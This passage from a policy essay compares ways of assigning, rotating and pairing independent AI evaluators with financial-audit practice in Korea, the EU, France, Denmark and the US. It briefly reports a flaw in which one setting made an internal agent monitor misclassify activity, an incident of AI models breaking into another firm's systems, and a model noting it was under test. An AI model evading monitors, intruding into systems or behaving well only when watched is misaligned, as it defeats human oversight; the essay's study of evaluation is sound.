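In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. It would have created a board, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to choose the rating agency that gave each new structured security its first rating. Investors' representatives would have held most of the seats, with at least one seat each for the issuers and the agencies. The board could have used a lottery or rotation, and would have considered the accuracy of each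 agency's past ratings. The issuer would still have paid for the rating, and could have bought further ratings from agencies of its choice.

The House bill had no such provision, and when negotiators merged the two bills they replaced the board with a study. The final law required the SEC to set up an assignment system only if it judged one necessary or appropriate, and to use Franken's design unless it found a better one. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC's new rules for rating agencies in 2014 did not include assignment.

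Opponents, including the large agencies, had argued that guaranteed work would weaken the incentive to rate well, that the board might pick an agency without the right expertise, and that investors would take its choice as a government endorsement. Nobody tested these objections. The first is the most serious for AI, because guaranteed work frees an evaluator to be honest but also lets it be lazy. Franken's answer was to tie future assignments to past accuracy. That is easier with credit ratings than with AI, because bonds default often enough to show which agencies were wrong.

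### The UK's skilled persons

British financial regulators have a narrower power. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a bank or other regulated firm to be reviewed by a "skilled person", such as an accountant or a lawyer. Either the firm appoints the reviewer with the regulator's approval or the regulator appoints one directly, and the firm pays in both cases.

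The regulator orders a review when it has a particular concern, so it can define the questions and look for a reviewer who knows the subject. The Financial Conduct Authority keeps a panel of approved firms so that it doesn't have to start a new search each time. The Act also requires a firm's suppliers and advisers to help the reviewer. A similar duty would help AI evaluators, because a developer can otherwise defeat an evaluation by withholding documents.

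The weakness of these reviews is that somebody has to notice a problem first. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a law extending them to AI would need to define what triggers one. A regulator that waits for an incident may learn that a model is dangerous only after its release.

### Proposals to assign AI evaluators

An early proposal of this kind, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), suggests that AI companies pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start the fund, and an independent non-profit would run it.

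The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a larger role for the government. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards, finance the market so that new firms can enter, and assign auditors to audits. The money would come from fees that AI companies choose to pay.

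The weak point is that participation is voluntary. A developer unhappy with its assigned auditors could stop paying, and a clearinghouse with only a few large contributors would lose much of its funding. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions, has a related problem. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta for further money.

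Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the fees to be compulsory. In their November 2026 design, one body decides which organisations qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs), the American term for officially recognised AI evaluators. A separately governed "fund administrator" collects the money, assigns the work and pays for it. Developers and IVOs have no say in the administrator's governance. Developers pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on the expected workload.

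An IVO bids for an evaluation by submitting a plan of what it would test and how. An allocation committee reviews the bids, and its members serve fixed terms and must declare conflicts. The committee first removes bids that fall short on expertise, security or staffing, then compares costs among the rest. If several bidders qualify, it chooses between them by rotation or competitive selection. The developer can object that an IVO has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but cannot choose a replacement.

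The administrator pays when the IVO reaches agreed milestones, such as completing its data collection, and does not see the findings. Payment depends on whether certified staff followed the approved plan. An IVO earns no more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures. Part of the fund is a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the developer nor the original evaluator can veto its use. Panels of other IVOs, modelled on the skilled-person reviews, would settle disputes over findings.

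AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also warns about developers choosing their verifiers but favors compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks loses its own money, up to the policy limit. Developers could still shop for a lenient insurer, but leniency would cost the insurer more than it costs an evaluator paid by the hour.

### Who controls the assigning body?

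The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence. This is part of its case for using private auditors, but its clearinghouse would itself be federal. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and safety, a nominally independent division, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration with that kind of access to the body that assigns evaluators could have it choose lenient ones for developers the administration favours and hostile ones for those it disfavours.

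Kalkar and colleagues exclude companies from the fund's governance and suggest giving the body that designates IVOs some independence from politics. They also want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget, which gives politicians a way to regain influence. Evaluators also have their own interests, as Korea's accountants did when they lobbied for designation.

A lottery leaves less room for capture because software draws the name at random, though an official can still decide which names go into the draw. Kalkar and colleagues' committee has far more discretion, because it has to judge which evaluator knows most about a particular risk. A reasonable compromise would be for the committee to list the qualified IVOs and then pick from the list by lot.

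Some speakers at the Korean roundtable favoured letting the company choose from several auditors named by the regulator. This would help with expertise but bring back much of the opinion shopping. If a quarter of qualified AI evaluators are lenient and developers know which ones, a single random draw gives a developer a lenient evaluator 25 percent of the time. A developer choosing among three random names can get a lenient one about 58 percent of the time (1 − 0.75³).

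### Expertise and time before a release

How much an assigned evaluator needs to know about the developer depends on the work. An evaluator new to the developer can run a fixed set of biology questions on a model once it has access and the right settings. Judging whether a developer's internal safeguards work is closer to auditing a large company, and a newcomer might need months to learn who does what. Assigning a different evaluator to each new model would mean repeating that learning.

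It would also be slow. In Korea a company learns which auditor it has provisionally been assigned about 40 days before the deadline for signing a contract, and it has to file its data weeks before that. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI developers release a new model about every two months on average. Their own procedure for assigning evaluators, with bids, committee decisions and possible objections, could easily take up most of that time, and a developer under competitive pressure could fairly complain.

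The obvious solution is for a regulator to assign an evaluator to a developer in advance, for a term of two or three years that covers every release in that period. The regulator could also keep a panel of specialists for particular risks. The evaluator would have time to learn the developer's systems, and the developer could not delay a test by disputing the assignment at the last minute. But the two sides would get to know each other well, and the evaluator might start thinking about a job or a contract with the developer after its term ended.

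## Italy and the European Union: mandatory rotation of audit firms

Rotation rules limit familiarity between auditor and client by forcing a change, but some of the auditor's knowledge is lost. In accounting, firm rotation requires a company to hire a different audit firm, while partner rotation requires only that the firm replace the partner who leads the audit. Partner rotation is now common around the world. Regulators have disagreed about firm rotation since Italy introduced it in 1975, and both sides can cite research.

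### Arguments for and against a forced change

An auditor who has worked with the same finance director for fifteen years may accept an explanation that a newcomer would question. Objecting to a doubtful valuation is also harder for an auditor who passed it last year than for a newcomer, because the auditor would have to admit a mistake.

Replacing the partner deals with some of this, although the new partner may hesitate to contradict a colleague. But the firm keeps the client's future fees, so *V* in the earlier inequality hardly changes. Only firm rotation sets a date after which the fees stop. A new firm also brings its own procedures and may examine areas the old firm never checked.

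The main argument against rotation, which Korean companies also make about designated auditors, is that new auditors know too little about the client and so have to rely heavily on what managers say. New auditors may also bid low to win the work and plan to recover the loss later, which gives them a strong reason not to upset the client early on. An auditor who knows the job will end may put less effort into learning the business, a risk Pettinicchio (2020) raises in *Empirical evidence* about rules that rotate both firms and partners.

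Rotation can even help companies shop for favorable audit opinions. Investors may ask questions when a company dismisses its auditor, but they expect a change that the law requires, and the company usually still picks the successor.

### Fifty years of rules

Italian auditors served three-year terms that a client could renew twice, for a maximum of nine years. Spain adopted a nine-year limit in 1988 and repealed it in 1995, before it could force any client to change auditors.

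The European Union mandated audit firm rotation in Regulation 537/2014, most of which has applied since June 2016. An audit firm may audit a listed company, bank or insurer for at most ten years, and must then wait four years before auditing it again. Member states may shorten this limit, or extend it to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if it hires two firms to audit jointly. Accountancy Europe (2022), the profession's European federation, counted 18 European countries that allow an extension after a tender. In 15 of them the extension is ten years, so a company can keep the same firm for 20.

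To prevent evasion, the regulation provides that if an audit firm merges with another, the years that either has served count towards the limit. Guidelines from CEAOB, the committee of EU audit regulators, say that a short absence doesn't reset the count. The departing firm must give its successor access to certain earlier reports to the company's audit committee and to regulators.

Lead partners must leave an audit after seven years and stay away for three. The firm must also replace the audit team's other senior staff one at a time.

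Unlike the European Union, the United States does not require companies to change audit firms. Lead partners must rotate after five years, but the regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, dropped the idea of mandatory firm rotation after legislators objected, as Tysiac reported in *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014).

In South Africa, mandatory firm rotation lasted two months. From 1 April 2023, the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA) limited audit firms to ten years with the same client, partly because some had kept a client for 80 years or more. The Supreme Court of Appeal struck the rule down on 31 May, according to its *Media Summary of Judgment Delivered in the Supreme Court of Appeal* (2023). The IRBA had the power to set competence and auditing standards, and the court held that a limit on whom companies may appoint was neither.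 A separate statute still limits individual auditors to five years.

The judgment did not depend on whether rotation works. By then, 91 percent of listed entities had already changed firms, according to a board figure reported in The Accountant. IRBA has since proposed legislation to restore the rule. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to rotate evaluators should explicitly give the regulator that power, because a general power to set evaluation standards might not be enough.

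### Nine years in Italy

*Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) examined audit fees, audit hours and the reliability of companies' earnings figures in Italy. In their first year, new audit firms charged 16 percent less than normal and worked 17 percent more hours, so they earned roughly 28 percent less per hour. Their later fees were higher than normal and more than made up for the discount. Outgoing firms charged 7 percent more than normal in their final year but didn't reduce their effort.

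The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of audit firm than in later years. Those three years are a third of a nine-year engagement. The researchers concluded that Italy's experience does not support mandatory rotation.

A second Italian study explains a similar pattern differently. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, expected audits to be worse in the first two three-year terms, when the audit firm was hoping for renewal, than in the third, when renewal was impossible. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, an article by Zanella from Bocconi University, reports that the study confirmed this expectation.

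Both studies found better audits late in the engagement. By the third term, however, the firm knew its client well and also had no reappointment to lose, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement. If knowledge of the client explains it, regulators should allow long engagements. If having no reappointment to lose explains it, regulators could get some of the same benefit sooner by giving auditors a single term that the client can neither renew nor cut short.

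Comparing early years with late ones also cannot show whether Italy was better off with the rule. As in Korea, the prospect of a successor may have made auditors more careful in every year, and the comparison would miss that benefit.

### Changing the people

The evidence for rotating individual audit partners is somewhat better. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang used an unusually direct measure, a record of audit adjustments in China. An adjustment is a correction that the auditor gets the client to make before it publishes its accounts, so it shows that the auditor overruled the client. Adjustments were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year.

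The first-year result is what one would expect from a fresh look. The last-year result suggests that partners became stricter because a successor was about to see their work. In the inequality, an approaching handover raised *q*, the chance of exposure. More adjustments could also mean that clients had drafted worse accounts, but there is no obvious reason they would do so just when the law required a new partner.

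Changing partners may achieve less if the old partner can return. China requires only a two-year break, and *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that returning partners tended to treat former clients more favourably. Companies that had faced larger audit adjustments just before the break ended were more likely to get their old partner back, which looks much like opinion shopping within the audit firm. CUHK Business School also raises the problem of close ties between outgoing and incoming auditors in China. A successor who is a friend of the departing partner may not look hard for mistakes.

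Factory inspections provide evidence from outside accounting. International brands pay auditors to check whether their suppliers meet codes on working conditions. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, all conducted by one company, at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same supplier and allowed for the number of earlier audits, since factories tend to fix problems over time.

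Audit teams reported 4 percent fewer violations when a member had audited the supplier before, or 6.2 when the expected average was 6.5. The auditing company said it assigned staff mostly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors on easier visits. The study could not establish why these teams reported fewer violations. Returning auditors may have been too friendly with the supplier or looked only where they had looked before, but some may have learned which violations were harmless.

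The effect of a returning auditor is smaller than some others in the same data. Audits found 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid instead of the brand, which is about twice the effect of a returning auditor. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more reported violations, so two courses would roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor.

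Short and colleagues advise brands to have auditing companies rotate their staff. They also mention that California goes further by requiring companies that report greenhouse gas emissions to change their verification company every six years. Their study compared individuals within one auditing company, so it is weak evidence for changing auditing companies.

### Why the studies disagree

European evidence since the reform points the opposite way from the Chinese evidence. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied key audit matters, the part of an audit report where the auditor describes the audit's most difficult areas. New firms brought a fresh look, while new partners seemed to have limited influence. The results were similar for forced and voluntary changes, and Federsel takes them as support for firm rotation.

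The difference may arise partly because European rules require audit firms to replace senior staff gradually. A new partner joins a team with established habits and uses the firm's standard methods. In Europe, changing what auditors examine may therefore require a new firm.

The studies also measure different things. A change in key audit matters shows that an auditor considered different topics important, but not that it caught more errors. Audit adjustments show errors the auditor corrected. The earnings measures used in Italy, like the accruals in the Korean research, are only indirect signs of the auditor's work. A new firm could ask better questions in its first year and still miss errors an experienced one would have caught.

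Reviews of the research mostly favour partner rotation. *The audit mandatory rotation rule* (Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio, 2015) found that studies had not shown the benefits of firm rotation to outweigh its costs. *Auditor rotation* (Cameran and Pettinicchio, 2026), which considers more recent work, concludes that firm rotation has limited or negative effects on quality, while partner rotation may offer a better balance. Mara Cameran is an author of both reviews and both Italian studies, so the four are not independent. Still, nobody seems to have strong evidence that firm rotation improves audits overall.

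### How long should an AI evaluator stay?

A ten-year limit, which the EU also uses for audits of large online platforms, would have almost no effect in AI. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is less than ten years old. Kalkar and colleagues report a pace of one new model every two months. At that pace, one evaluator could test about 60 models from the same developer before it had to leave.

It makes more sense to limit an evaluator's tenure by months or years than by number of models, because familiarity grows between people and persists when the developer releases a new model. The limit should be much shorter than ten years.

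A shorter limit on engagements makes candour the less costly choice for a larger share of the engagement, as the hypothetical evaluator from the first section illustrates. Candour costs it 30 percent of the profit it still expects from the developer, while softening a report costs it $250,000. At a profit of $1 million a year, candour starts to cost less than softening when about ten months of work remain. Those ten months are 8 percent of a ten-year engagement but 42 percent of a two-year one.

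A short term also means that newcomers do more of the work. If an evaluator needs six months to learn a developer's systems, which is a guess, it spends a quarter of a two-year term learning, compared with 5 percent of a ten-year term. The term should also be non-renewable, because an evaluator that hopes to renew a two-year term is under pressure every two years.

The first evaluations inside AI companies give some idea of how much a new evaluator can do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In one, in March 2026, one employee of the evaluator METR spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing one setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. It called the flaw "highly non-obvious"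 to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

An outsider found in three weeks a problem that the company's own staff had missed, but only after learning how the system worked from the inside. Either side of the rotation debate could therefore cite this case, and no one knows what the same person would have found after a year.

For the second evaluation, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to investigate an incident in which the company's models had broken into another firm's systems. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six, because they had to clear up questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. An evaluator that already knew the data might have needed less time, although limited access caused some of the difficulty.

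Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay inside developers continuously, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. They argue that internal systems change so quickly that a periodic review soon goes out of date, and that evaluators who stay can check whether the developer's fixes still work. They accept that rotation reduces familiarity and the risk of capture, but point out that it disrupts continuity and requires enough evaluators to take turns. Where there are too few, they suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the developer periodically review the findings.

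The speed of change slightly weakens the case for continuity, because some of what an evaluator learned last year will be obsolete. But knowing where a company keeps its records and which engineers to ask should remain useful for longer. The suggested reviewers would help counter familiarity, but they would do much less about dependence on the developer, because they work for the same organisation as the evaluator, and that organisation wants to keep its access.

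### Three ways to rotate

| What changes | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The whole evaluation organisation | Reduces familiarity, and ends dependence on future work as the term runs out | The newcomer knows little, and may still fear dismissal early in the term |
| Only the team leader and senior staff | Reduces familiarity while keeping most of the knowledge | The organisation still wants the developer's fees and access |
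| A second evaluator, while the first one stays | Gives a newcomer regular chances to check the first evaluator's work | The developer must admit two organisations, and someone must pay both |

Replacing the whole evaluation organisation works best for standard tests, which a newcomer can run with the right settings and access. Replacing an evaluator that works inside a developer would require a much fuller handover than the European audit rules do. The successor would want the old evaluator's test records, its list of known weaknesses and any concerns that the developer had not resolved. A confidentiality agreement could prevent the old evaluator from sharing these, so a law or the original contract would have to allow it. If only a few evaluators are qualified, two might take turns. Each would then have a reason to be lenient about the other's past work, and the Chinese evidence on returning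 partners suggests they might be lenient with the developer too.

Replacing people in stages is the least disruptive option. Suppose a team of six works inside a developer, each person serves for three years, and two leave every year. Right after each change, four of the six still have at least a year's experience there. Staged replacement should be a minimum requirement for any long evaluation, but it barely changes *V*. It therefore works better for an evaluator that the developer cannot dismiss than for one that has to win the next contract.

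Keeping one evaluator and changing the other is the most promising design for judging a developer's internal safeguards, although the rotation studies don't test it. The continuing evaluator would follow the systems from month to month. Every year or so, a different organisation would repeat some of its tests, read a sample of its records and spend part of its time searching wherever it liked. The new organisation could learn faster by questioning the continuing evaluator than by starting alone, but it would have to avoid adopting that evaluator's assumptions. The Chinese results give some reason for optimism, since audit partners there seem to have become stricter when they knew someone else was about to see their work.

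The developer should not choose the newcomer. If it did, it would get a fresh chance to find a lenient evaluator every year.

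## France and Denmark: two auditors instead of one

A company can also hire two audit firms for a joint audit. France has required this of its listed companies since 1966, and Denmark did so from 1930 until 2005. Both firms sign the opinion, so a client seeking a favourable one has to persuade both, and each firm knows that a competitor will read its files. This should raise *q*, the chance of exposure in the earlier inequality.

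### How two firms reach one opinion

H3C's *Joint Audit in France* (2022), a guide from what was then the French audit regulator, describes the procedure:

1. Each firm studies the company, works out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, and decides how large an error would matter.
2. The firms agree on a plan and divide the detailed checks.
3. Each firm reviews the other's checks, evidence and conclusions. This is called cross-review.
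4. They discuss the hardest questions together and with management, then sign one report. If they disagree, the report gives both views.

A firm that signs without recording a disagreement shares responsibility for the opinion. If the opinion was faulty and caused a loss, the victim can claim full compensation from either firm, which can then recover the other's share. Each firm therefore has a financial reason to read its partner's files carefully and to dissent publicly when it has doubts.

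*Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a joint audit from a double audit, in which two firms each do the whole job, and from a dual audit, in which each firm examines different information and gives its own opinion. In a joint audit, most checks are done by only one of the two firms. The other can catch a bad conclusion but may never learn about evidence that nobody looked for. A later re-audit, like the backchecks in Gujarat, starts after the first auditor has committed to a result, so the two auditors can't agree on a common line beforehand, but it may come too late to prevent harm.

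### Why France kept the rule and Denmark dropped it

Companies in both countries found ways to have two auditors in name only. A 1993 report found that at 20 of France's hundred largest companies, both auditors belonged to the same network. The profession's code of conduct banned the practice the same year. H3C later set rough limits on how the two firms could divide hours and fees, presuming that a split within 60–40 was balanced and that one beyond 70–30 was not. Its inspectors checked how the firms divided them.

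Danish law did not specify how the two auditors should divide the work. In about half the companies in one survey, a single firm did at least 80 percent of the audit. Danes began to talk of "lunch auditors", who attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed. According to H3C's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, a summary of research by three academics, true lunch auditors were apparently uncommon, but people kept using the name. After a major financial scandal, the Danish parliament voted in 2001 to end the two-auditor requirement from 2005. That year 68 percent of listed companies chose a single auditor, and by 2019 98 percent did.

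This shows that Danish companies did not think a second auditor was worth its fee. It is weaker evidence of whether investors lost anything, since a company may also prefer to have one fewer firm questioning its accounts.

### What the second auditor cost and achieved

The best-known study of the Danish change, by Cédric Lesage, Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel and Jaana Kettunen, followed non-financial listed companies from 2002 to 2010. *Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021), a review for the Dutch finance ministry, reports the study's finding that companies with two auditors paid 10 to 25 percent more than companies with one, although the difference faded after three years. The study found no significant difference in abnormal accruals, the indirect sign of manipulated profits that researchers also used in Korea.

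That finding should count against joint audits as Denmark ran them. It is weaker evidence against balanced ones, because in many companies the law had removed a second auditor who did little. Companies also chose whether to keep two auditors after 2005, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In France, every company that publishes consolidated accounts must have two auditors, so researchers have to look abroad for companies with one auditor to compare them with. Paul André and colleagues compared France with Italy and the UK from 2007 to 2011 and found that audit fees were about 40 percent higher in France, with no difference in abnormal accruals. *Joint Audit*, from the International Federation of Accountants, gives a smaller difference for all but the largest companies, with French fees 10 to 28 percent higher than British fees in 2017. *Mandatory joint audit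 and audit quality* (2021) also found similar accruals in large companies in France and elsewhere in Europe.

By contrast, the newest study, *Mandated joint audits* (Biswas, Lont and colleagues, 2026), found that higher French fees went together with lower audit risk, and concluded that the higher fees paid for extra effort and better audits. One of its measures was how readily auditors warned that a company might not survive. This is a more direct measure than accruals because the auditor decides whether to issue the warning. But French auditors also serve six-year terms, and French law long restricted the other services they could sell to clients. Either rule could make an auditor bolder, and comparing countries can't easily separate their effects from the effect of having a second auditor.

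Most studies find higher fees but not better audits. An experiment with Dutch auditors from one large firm suggests one possible reason. The auditors had to judge whether a company could stay in business. Those who were told they were in a joint audit made the least sceptical judgements, and those who expected a review inside their own firm made the most sceptical. The first group may have relaxed because they would share any blame. However, the experiment tested only individual judgements, whereas in a real joint audit the other firm has a chance to object.

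The second auditor does sometimes object. At the French media group Vivendi Universal in the early 2000s, Arthur Andersen stayed silent about the accounting for a deal involving the broadcaster BSkyB. The smaller joint auditor, Salustro Reydel, disclosed the irregularity and had the support of the financial markets regulator. But *Joint audit*, by Marnet, Barone and Gwilliam, quotes an anonymous partner at a large firm who pointed out that BCCI, the bank behind one of Britain's biggest frauds, also had joint auditors.

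Joint audits may do more for competition. In 2018 the Big Four, the largest international audit firms, held 55 percent of audits of French public interest entities, while the EU average was 70 percent. They collected 72 percent of the fees in France and 90 percent in the EU. Much of the difference comes from one French firm, Mazars, which probably survived as a major competitor because of the joint audit rule. In Denmark, the Big Four's share of audits rose after the rule ended.

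### Which two auditors?

Which auditors are paired seems to matter, though studies disagree about which pairing is best. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, compared French companies with no, one or two Big Four auditors. Companies with one had smaller profit-inflating abnormal accruals than companies with none, and those with two had smaller ones still. Companies chose their own auditors, so some of this difference may reflect the kind of company that hires a Big Four firm.

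Two other French studies supported pairing a Big Four firm with a smaller one. In one, companies with such a pair were more likely to write down overvalued acquisitions when economic conditions warranted it. In the other, Sophie Marmousez suggested that two Big Four firms tend to rely on each other because they use similar methods and risk similar damage to their reputations.

A weak partner firm can also make an audit worse. In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014), Mingcherng Deng, Tong Lu, Dan Simunic and Minlei Ye model audit firms as paying for evidence. They assume that a big firm can gather extra evidence more cheaply than a small one and bears a larger share of the cost of a wrong opinion, such as lawsuits and lost reputation. They also assume working together has no fixed cost.

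A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose each unit of evidence reduces the expected loss from a wrong opinion by $100. A big firm pays $10 for its first unit, $20 for its second, and so on. If it works alone, it stops at ten units, because an eleventh would cost $110 and save only $100. If two big firms split the loss equally, each saves only $50 per unit and stops at five. Together they still collect ten units, at a total cost of $300 instead of $550.

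If a big firm bears 70 percent of the loss, a small firm bears 30 percent, and the small firm's costs rise in steps of $15, the big firm stops at seven units of evidence and the small firm at two. The audit then rests on nine units instead of ten. Each firm free rides by ignoring the part of the loss that falls on the other, and here that outweighs the benefit of a second auditor.

The published model predicts the same pattern. Two big firms gather as much evidence as one and charge less, while a big and a small firm gather less than one big firm alone. Its fee prediction fits most of the data badly, probably because coordination does cost something.

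According to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, an earlier version of the model included a second danger, that two auditors competing to please a client would let it shop for opinions within a single audit. Britain's audit regulator similarly worried that a client could play one firm off against the other on difficult judgements. France makes this harder by requiring both firms to sign and to report any disagreement.

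### Two evaluators and one flaw

The usual argument for a second evaluator is that two are less likely than one to miss a flaw. Suppose each of two evaluators has a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a model. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

Errors are rarely independent. If the correlation between the two evaluators' misses is *r*, the chance that both miss the flaw is

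0.09 + 0.21 × *r*

| Correlation between misses | Both miss the flaw | At least one misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 46.8% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

Evaluators' errors can be correlated because they run the same benchmarks, hire people with the same training, or see only what the developer shows them. Restricted access is the hardest of these causes to remove. Suppose that 20 percent of serious flaws lie in systems that the developer opens to nobody. Each evaluator misses all of those and 12.5 percent of the others, which still comes to 30 percent of all serious flaws. Two evaluators together miss about 21 percent. Adding a third would reduce this only to just over 20 percent, compared with 2.7 percent if the three evaluators' errors were independent. Opening the closed systems to one evaluator would help much more than hiring a third.

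The last column of the table matters if the developer controls publication. With one evaluator, a developer whose model has the flaw gets a clean report 30 percent of the time. With two independent evaluators, it gets at least one clean report 51 percent of the time. If the developer can publish that report and withhold the other, adding a second evaluator leaves the public worse informed.

Treating a model as dangerous whenever either evaluator raises an alarm solves that problem but creates more false alarms. If each evaluator independently raises a false alarm on 5 percent of safe models, almost 10 percent of safe models will face at least one. The evaluators therefore need a way to examine each other's evidence, as joint auditors do.

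### Several evaluators on one AI model

Developers of leading AI models already invite several outside bodies to test new releases, but this usually resembles a dual audit more than a joint one. The British and American government institutes have concentrated on national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, Apollo Research looks mainly for deception, and METR measures how well models work on their own. A model tested by all four may therefore get only one opinion on each danger.

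AI evaluators also differ in their access to models. Charnock and colleagues list tests on pre-release versions, on variants without the usual safeguards, and on models that developers use only internally. If one evaluator tests a model with safeguards and another tests it without them, their results can differ even if neither made a mistake.

Two evaluators do sometimes test the same model. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, both the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested it for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic reported on their work in its own system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. The two evaluators neither issued a joint opinion nor publicly disagreed. Apollo found little deception, but the model often generated remarks that it was being tested, and Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the model's good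 behaviour. A model that behaves better under test could lead every evaluator to underestimate its misaligned behaviour, so agreement between two of them is less reassuring than the 9 percent figure suggests.

METR and Redwood Research came closer to a joint audit in 2026, when they investigated the OpenAI incident together. But neither could question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Because both organisations worked under the same restrictions, the second could challenge the first one's reasoning but could not supply the missing evidence.

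Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary expertise. A biology specialist and a cybersecurity specialist could assess more risks together, but neither could easily catch the other's mistakes. Redundancy requires two evaluators to examine the same danger, preferably with different methods.

For the most serious dangers, it would be worth paying two evaluators to do the central tests separately. Each should record its conclusions before seeing the other's, because an early exchange could influence their judgments. They could then review each other's evidence and publish a single report that states any remaining disagreement. Less critical work could be divided, with a minimum share for each evaluator so that neither has only a token role. Running the central tests twice would cost more than a French joint audit, which avoids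 most duplication, and would take more of the short time before a release.

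## Sarbanes-Oxley: the ban on advising the firm one audits

A second auditor gives little protection if the client also buys consulting from both firms. Audit firms have long sold their clients tax planning, computer systems and advice on acquisitions, sometimes for more than they charge for the audit. In 2002, section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned much of this at companies listed in the United States. Several AI evaluators now sell a similar mix of services, mostly without such a rule.

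### Why advice endangers an audit

One danger is the self-review threat described in the accountants' code. A firm may be slow to notice faults in its own work, even if that work was unpaid.

The other danger is financial. Suppose an audit earns the firm $200,000 a year in profit and consulting for the same client earns it $1 million. In the earlier inequality, *V* is then six times what it would be for the audit alone. The chance *p* of being punished for candour also rises, because a listed company cannot dismiss its auditor unnoticed but can give its next consulting project to another firm without telling anyone. The legal scholar John Coffee drew attention to this form of punishment in 2002.

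Banning particular services addresses self-review, but an auditor can still come to depend financially on a client that buys plenty of other advice. The European Union therefore also caps fees for permitted services. When a listed company's auditor has sold it such services for three years in a row, the fees for them in the next year may not exceed 70 percent of the average audit fee over those three years.

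### What section 201 bans

Congress passed the law in response to the collapse of Enron, an energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in outside partnerships. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audit work and $27 million for other services. Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Soon afterwards Andersen removed an in-house expert, Carl Bass, from Enron matters after Enron complained. Bass had objected to some of Enron's accounting. The $25 million in audit fees alone gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy, so the case is a weaker argument for the ban than it looks.

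Section 201 makes it illegal for an audit firm to provide certain services to a listed company while auditing it:

- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial work
- taking over the company's internal audit
- management or human resources functions
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

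The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can add to the list of banned services and grant exemptions case by case. The audit firm may sell the company any other service, including tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves it in advance. The implementing rules relax several of the bans where the results of the service can be expected not to come up in the audit, which fits a law aimed mainly at preventing auditors from reviewing their own work.

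The ban covers only the companies a firm audits, so the firm may still install an accounting system for any other company. Several large firms sold their consulting arms around 2000 and have since built new ones. Section 206 separately bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit at that firm within the previous year.

### Did advisory fees make audits worse?

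Congress had little evidence, because American companies had begun to publish what they paid their auditors for non-audit services only in early 2001. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first disclosures, from about 3,000 companies. It found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, both of which are signs that managers may be adjusting profits.

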